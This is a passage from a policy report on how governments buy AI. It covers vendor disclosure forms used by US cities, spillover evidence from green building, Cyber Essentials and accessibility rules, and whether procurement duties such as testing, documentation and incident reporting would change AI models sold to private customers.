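The sample may overstate or understate how much vendors disclose. These vendors chose to work with the coalition, so firms that stay away may disclose even less. But a vendor that writes little on a public form may say more in a private meeting. The researchers warn that the scores are indicative and should not be treated as verdicts on individual products.

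### How officials used the answers

Officials wanted different things from the FactSheet. A finance specialist cared whether the product solved the problem and didn't want technical detail. An AI programme manager looked first at the training data, because she worried about harm to women and people of colour. The coalition mostly checked that forms were complete and left each agency to judge the content.

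Many agencies lack the staff to do that. In the earlier interviews, a privacy specialist said her department asked vendors for performance figures but did not know which were good enough. Agencies therefore often relied on outside security certifications. Like FedRAMP's, these don't cover accuracy.

The forms were more useful as the start of a conversation. For example, one vendor wrote that it managed bias through mandatory human review. An official could then ask who reviews the outputs, how many they check and how often they change one. Another privacy specialist said that a vendor had answered as well as it could because it trusted her agency not to use the form as a "gotcha".

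### What made an answer useful

The most useful answers gave officials something they could check or act on. The vendor of an office chatbot defined its measure as the share of answers that were correct and addressed the question, and reported 79.5% against a target of 90%. The vendor's answer got only a middle score because it didn't describe the method. But an office that asked the chatbot 200 questions a day could expect around 41 unsatisfactory answers and plan for them, if its questions resembled those in the vendor's test. To check this, officials could ask which questions the vendor used.

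It also helped cities when vendors named the source of their training data. One vendor said it trained its chatbot on pages its government customers had already published, so a city would know that an outdated page could produce an outdated answer. Disclosing a weakness helped even more. A drone company told a city where its autonomous system was inaccurate, and the city wrote its usage policy to keep the drones out of those places.

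The coalition could change the form to get more answers like these. It could split the performance question into separate boxes for the measure, result, test data and date, so that a missing number would be obvious. Several interviewees suggested a standard list of common underlying models to choose from, so that small firms wouldn't have to guess about another company's training data. A city could also attach the completed form to the contract, so that a demonstrably false answer would breach it.

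### When a vendor declines to answer

Vendor refusals came up often in the 2024 interviews. Vendors cited intellectual property when they declined to complete FactSheets, and some wouldn't say whether they would train their models on the city's data. Others refused to give accuracy figures by demographic group.

When a vendor won't answer a city's questions, the simplest response is to buy something else. An IT director the researchers call Rebecca asked a vendor for basic performance information and was told it was "proprietary". Her city council had passed a policy that required AI review and didn't allow that answer, so she rejected the product. The policy gave her authority over colleagues who might otherwise have pushed the purchase through.

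A city that still wants the product can test it. One department used a gunshot detection system whose vendor shared no evaluations, so staff devised their own measures and monitored the system. Testing before buying would be better, but cities usually had to sign a contract before they could use the product. A city could first ask for a short trial and test the system on 100 real resident questions with known answers. If the vendor refuses that too, the city has good reason to look for another vendor.

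Cities have fewer options once they are under contract. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but video call software is easier to replace than payroll software. For payroll, a city's realistic options are to restrict how staff use the AI feature and to demand answers from the vendor before renewal.

### Review before purchase in San José

San José requires a procurement review for all technology purchases. Under the city's *AI Handbook* (2024), the digital privacy officer first rates an AI system by how much harm it could do and whether the people affected can opt out. If the rating is unclear, the officer should normally choose the higher one. Predictive policing and licence plate readers always require a full review, while video recommendations on the city's YouTube channel don't require one.

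For a riskier system, the department completes an impact assessment and the vendor must complete the FactSheet. The privacy officer and the cybersecurity office then review the project, and the privacy officer can approve or deny it. The city publishes both documents for approved systems, and departments report on them every year. The handbook also tells staff to ask consultants whether they use AI in work for the city, a use that the federal language-model clause mostly leaves out.

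The review normally starts with a purchase request, so an employee who signs up for a free tool might never trigger it. A product update can also trigger a review, but only if someone notices the update. The handbook describes the officer's powers but doesn't record their use, so it doesn't show how often San José has rejected a product.

New York City instead requires its agencies to disclose tools they already use. Agencies reported 86 tools for 2025, up from 55 a year earlier, and 39 of the 58 participating agencies reported none, according to the city's Office of Technology & Innovation in *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). Some entries are far more detailed than the vendors' forms. The children's services agency built its own tool to choose which child protection investigations get an extra review, and reports training it on about 815,000 past observations and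 testing it on another 205,000. This suggests that an agency can disclose such details when it owns the data and isn't selling the tool. But the entry gives no accuracy figure, and residents learn about a tool only after it is in use.

### Shared questions without a shared veto

Cities badly need the expertise that the coalition shares. A small city can use questions that San José's privacy staff helped write instead of spending months developing its own. But each of the 900 agencies still decides for itself what to buy. When Rebecca's city turned the vendor down, the vendor lost one customer and could offer the next city the same product with the same answer. A company that rejects GSA's contract clause risks losing many federal agencies as customers at once.

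The coalition could narrow this gap by recording which questions each vendor declined to answer. An early plan for its registry included a private view where agencies could compare their experiences with vendors. A warning there wouldn't bind anyone, but the next city considering that vendor would know what to ask.

Shared contracts offer more leverage, because a vendor that refuses the lead government's terms also loses possible sales to every city that might have joined later. Those terms could include a completed FactSheet, test results and a right to audit. Their usefulness depends largely on whether the lead government has someone who can evaluate what the vendor provides.

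## Whether government purchasing rules change the wider market

If San José gets a vendor to fix its chatbot, the next city to buy that chatbot will probably get the fix too, and so might a bank. The bank's fix would be spillover, a change in products or practices outside government caused by a purchasing rule. Supporters of AI purchasing rules often count on spillover because most people use AI that no government bought. The best evidence that it happens comes from California's building market, where governments were much bigger customers than they are for AI.

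### How a rule could spread

The simplest way government purchasing rules can change the wider market is by leading a supplier to change the one product it sells to everyone. If agencies will buy only office assistants that show their sources, a developer may find it cheaper to show sources to all its customers than to maintain two versions.

A purchasing rule can also make expertise easier and cheaper to hire. When agencies demand security assessments, more people train as assessors, and a private hospital can hire one sooner and for less. Other buyers may also copy the standard to save the work of writing their own. An insurer with no AI staff, for example, could ask its suppliers for the same documents that federal agencies ask for.

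Government demand can also crowd out private buyers when supply can't grow quickly, as Simcoe and Toffel (2014) note in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*. Few people know how to evaluate an advanced AI model, so if agencies hired most of them, private firms would struggle to get models tested. A sharp pass mark can also make good products worse, because suppliers that would have gone further may stop just above it.

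### Green buildings in California

Simcoe and Toffel studied LEED, a points-based certificate for green buildings that the non-profit US Green Building Council launched in 1998. By 2008, dozens of Californian cities had adopted green building policies, and most required LEED for the city's own new buildings. The main comparison left out cities that also imposed rules on private developers, so any increase in private LEED buildings would be spillover from the cities' own purchasing.

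The cities with these policies were larger, richer, better educated and greener than the rest, so comparing them directly would be misleading. Simcoe and Toffel instead grouped cities by population and by the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a stand-in for residents' environmental tastes. For example, they compared a city with 110,000 people and a 0.9% Prius share only with cities that had 100,000 to 120,000 people and a share between 0.8% and 1%. They dropped cities that had no match, including Los Angeles, San Francisco and Berkeley, which left 26 cities with a policy and 180 without. These two groups were also similar in income, education and solar projects, which Simcoe and Toffel had not used for matching.

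They made a second comparison between 80 cities that bordered a city with a policy, but had none themselves, and 291 similar cities.

| Extra per year of the policy | Cities with a policy | Their neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Private buildings registered for LEED | 2.1 (about 30%) | 0.15 (12%) |
| Professionals with LEED accreditation | 9.2 (22%) | 0.7 (about 10%) |

Registering a building declares an intention to seek the certificate. The accredited professionals are mainly people such as architects, engineers and project managers who have passed an exam on the standard. The percentages compare each year's gain with the average total in the matched cities by 2008. That average was 7.4 private buildings in the main comparison, so a policy that had run for three years was associated with about six extra buildings. The 9.2 figure is statistically weaker than the others. The neighbours' gains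 are useful evidence because those cities had no green policy that might have led officials to speed up planning approval for green projects.

The results weakened when Simcoe and Toffel followed each city year by year. The gains in cities with a policy were still positive, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, while the neighbours' gains held up. Professionals in the neighbouring cities had also begun to get accredited at a faster rate before the policies took effect. Simcoe and Toffel suggest public debate before a policy could explain this. It could also mean green building was already growing in the region regardless of the policies.

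The spillover from the cities' green building policies doesn't seem to have come from making developers aware of LEED, because the effect was no larger in greener cities. Nor does it seem to have come from existing suppliers cutting their prices, because the effect was no larger in small cities, where competition is weaker. The explanation that fitted best was that developers didn't want to build green until they could hire people who knew how, while architects didn't want to train until somebody wanted green buildings. The cities helped to break this deadlock by offering a guaranteed source of work.

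That explanation requires accredited professionals and registered private buildings to influence each other, which a plain correlation can't show. To estimate each effect, economists use an instrument, something that shifts one and can affect the other only through that shift. For the number of professionals, Simcoe and Toffel used the number of cities with a green policy 25 to 50 miles away. Architects travel, so those policies should increase the supply of trained people nearby without otherwise affecting local developers. They estimated that multiplying the number of accredited professionals within 25 miles by about 2.7 produced 0.56 more registered private buildings in a city, nearly twice what the plain correlation implied. To estimate the reverse effect, they used the amount of new construction as the instrument and found that each registered private building produced about three more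 accredited professionals.

The assumption about distance is the weak point, because a developer who had worked in a city 40 miles away could have picked up the idea there without meeting a newly trained architect. But the finding fits an earlier study by Kenneth Corts, which Simcoe and Toffel extend. Corts found that more local filling stations began to sell ethanol where governments bought cars that could run on it as well as on petrol.

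Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their result to every market. Governments accounted for 26% of American spending on maintenance and repair construction. Developers also had other reasons to adopt LEED, because LEED buildings earned rents 3% to 5% higher and the standard was just becoming dominant. The study counts registrations and accredited people, and does not measure whether the buildings saved energy. AI safety standards are at a similarly early stage, but government's share of the AI market is far smaller.

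### Cyber Essentials in Britain

Britain's Cyber Essentials certificate is a comparable digital case. According to the UK government's *Cyber Essentials Scheme* (2025), suppliers bidding for certain contracts with central departments, their agencies and NHS bodies have had to hold the certificate, or show equivalent controls, since 2014. For the basic certificate, a firm assesses itself against five technical controls and an outside body verifies its answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing.

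Cyber Essentials issued 37,298 basic certificates and 11,950 Plus certificates between April 2024 and March 2025, 19% more than a year earlier, according to the *Cyber Essentials brochure* from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. That is still a small fraction of the country's millions of businesses.

DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), carried out by Pye Tait Consulting, drew on a survey of 606 organisations that held or had held the certificate and 516 that never had. Holders most often said their main reason for first getting certified was that government contracts required it (35%). Those holders were responding directly to the rule, so their certification isn't evidence of spillover into the wider market.

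Better evidence is that 15% of certificate holders required their own suppliers to have it, and another third were considering doing so. Among organisations that had never held the certificate, 23% said they were more likely to choose a supplier that did. The scheme also supports more than 900 assessors. Buyers are therefore copying the standard, and the supply of expertise has grown, as in California.

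It is less clear whether Cyber Essentials improved security. Certificate holders thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway, in which case the certificate only confirmed the security they would have had without it. The evaluators suspected overconfidence, since some interviewees said certification had exposed gaps they hadn't known about. In the UK government speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, an official said insurance data proved that the scheme works, because certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim. But careful firms are more likely to seek a certificate, and neither the survey nor the insurance figure separates the effect of certification from the effect of that care.

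The scheme probably spread partly because it is cheap and covers the firm's own computers. A small firm usually has one office network, so it can't easily secure only the part that serves the government.

### Accessibility reports in the United States

Section 508 of the US Rehabilitation Act has long required federal agencies to buy and use technology that is accessible to disabled people, such as websites that work with software that reads the page aloud. Suppliers commonly provide an accessibility conformance report, which states how far a product meets each requirement. Many publish these reports, so a university or a bank can read them too. Firms also normally build accessibility into the single product they sell to everyone, which should make it likely that the federal rule changes what other customers get.

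Yet much of the technology that agencies use still doesn't meet federal accessibility requirements. GSA's *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report* collected answers from 212 agencies and parts of agencies. Their technology averaged 1.96 out of 5 for meeting the requirements, and fewer than half of their most used websites, documents and systems met them fully. Suppliers aren't responsible for all of these failures, because some of the work is the agencies' own.

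Agencies did fairly well at writing accessibility into purchases, scoring 3.44, but scored only 2.00 for testing and fixing products. Fewer than 30% almost always checked whether what a supplier delivered met the requirements, and MeriTalk reported that nearly half failed to verify contracted technology. GSA had finished only a test version of a shared repository for suppliers' reports, which would let agencies reuse each other's checks. The scores are self-reported, and they can't show a trend because GSA changed the criteria for 2025.

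GSA did not measure the accessibility of products sold to private customers. But if most agencies don't reliably check, a supplier can overstate its product's accessibility with little risk, and has less reason to improve it for anyone. The same could happen with AI model cards if agencies don't check them.

### Separate government editions

Good measurements of FedRAMP's effect on commercial cloud customers or state governments are hard to find. Some suppliers told GAO that they had to update their infrastructure to meet the federal security requirements, but this would help private customers only if they used the same infrastructure. Many suppliers had built separate government versions by 2025, so private customers often did not. Microsoft's GCC High, one of these versions, spread into the defence industry, but largely because of the Pentagon's own rules for its contractors. States and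 cities can use GovRAMP, a non-profit programme modelled on FedRAMP, which is evidence that governments copy one another's standards but not that suppliers changed what they sell to private firms.

Separate government editions are the most direct barrier to spillover, because only agencies get the required change. FedRAMP's redesign should reduce the need for separate editions by making it easier to authorise ordinary commercial services. But its AI fast track required little that commercial products didn't already offer. When FedRAMP added ChatGPT Enterprise to the fast-track list in 2025, it noted that the product already had all the required features, such as company-managed logins.

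Entry costs make this worse. Authorisation has cost some suppliers millions of dollars, which large firms can afford more easily than small ones. Large firms can also afford to maintain a separate government edition. A small firm with one product would have to improve it for all its customers, but it is the least likely to apply.

A government edition of an AI model can be much cheaper than a second cloud, because a developer can run the same model for everyone and, for agencies, put a filter in front of it or change its standing instructions. A separate edition is useful when an agency wants fewer safeguards, as the CDC did with Claude.

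### Government's share of AI revenue

One developer, Anthropic, said in its stock market listing documents that government agency contracts bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first six months of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. If the share held for those six months, government contracts brought in less than $163 million.

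The president's February order to stop using Claude may have reduced the government's share of Anthropic's revenue, but the contracts were already small. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million in total, an amount the company now earns in a little over two days.

Under discounted offers that began in August 2025, each agency could buy ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok or Anthropic's assistant for $1 or less. If all 43 agencies that had signed up by December 2025 had bought all four, the developers together would have received about $124. The developers presumably hoped to charge much more later. Until they do, the revenue an agency can threaten to withdraw is trivial.

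If an agency wanted a change to the shared model that would cost Anthropic 1% of its revenue from other customers, Anthropic would lose more money by agreeing than by giving up all its government contracts. It would have good reason to offer the agency a filter instead. A change that costs the same however many people use the model, such as a $5 million testing programme, is easier to accept, because even 1% of Anthropic's revenue would cover it many times over.

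Some suppliers depend far more on government. SpaceX told investors that strong relationships with US agencies are critical to its business. A firm that sells gunshot detectors or benefits software may have hardly any private customers, so a purchasing rule could change its whole product. The benefits would then go mostly to residents of other cities and states, which is still worthwhile.

Revenue also understates the government's influence over Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warned investors of "significant reputational harm" from the Pentagon dispute, however the courts rule. Customers might delay purchases, drop them or demand extra protection in their contracts. The design software maker Figma, which had built AI features for its federal products on Claude, also warned in a filing that the government's action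 against Anthropic could harm its own sales to agencies (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others*, 2026).

Publicly calling a company a security risk can drive away private customers, but a government can't credibly threaten to do that over a missing bias test. If it used the label routinely, private customers would probably stop treating it as a warning. Ordinary purchasing rules have to rely on the value of the sale and whatever reputation comes with it.

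### Which AI duties would reach other customers

Each of the safety duties could affect a shared model, but a supplier often has a cheaper way to comply.

| Duty | Most likely effect | What would help everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A fix in the government edition | Tests of every new version before release |
| Documentation | No change to the model, but a record of the shared one | Publication of the record |
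| Incident reporting | Notices that only agencies see | Monitoring of all customers' use, and public notices |

Testing is the duty most likely to change the model itself. If a government test showed that a model readily helps with fraud, the developer could retrain it, and all its customers would get the safer version. The developer could instead block those requests only for agency staff, which is quicker, and I expect most would do that unless other customers also complained. An agency's tests on its own benefit rules would change nothing outside that agency.

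GSA's requirement that developers report weakened guardrails may affect the wider market more than the tests do. To know whether it has something to report, a developer has to compare each new version of its model with the old one. Agencies usually use the same underlying model as other customers, so a developer that finds a weakened guardrail before release might fix it for everyone to avoid having to report it. The clause doesn't require this comparison, however, so the effect depends on developers choosing to make it.

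Documentation takes almost no extra work to share, because a model card describes the same model whoever reads it. Under OMB's rule, the agency receives the card, and the developer decides whether anyone else sees it. If OMB required publication, a small business could use the card when choosing a product. As with the accessibility reports, the card would be useful only if someone checked it.

Of the procurement requirements, incident reporting is the least likely to affect the wider market in its current form. A supplier notifies a contracting officer, and a bank that uses the same model learns nothing. The bank could still benefit from the developer's search for faults, but only if the developer monitors its whole service. If a clause covers only government data, the developer can limit its search to government logs.

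The Cyber Essentials rule suggests getting round this by attaching the duty to the supplier's practices instead of its product. A government could buy only from developers that run misuse tests on every model they release, including models that no agency will use. A developer could refuse and lose very little. But the leading developers already do much of this testing, so agreeing would require little more of them, and the condition would make it harder to drop the tests later.

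Making expertise cheaper may be the most promising way for purchasing rules to change the wider market, because it depends less on how much of a developer's revenue comes from government. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends writing audits of advanced AI developers into purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. The paper argues that this could help the auditing market grow faster, but that purchasing rules are unlikely to fully address the risks. If a few agencies paid for regular audits, they could keep a small profession in work, as city buildings helped to do for LEED architects, and private buyers could then hire the same auditors.

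The comparison with California is limited because thousands of developers and architects worked with LEED, while only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. An auditor with five possible clients can't easily risk offending one of them, so the government would do better to pay the auditors itself.
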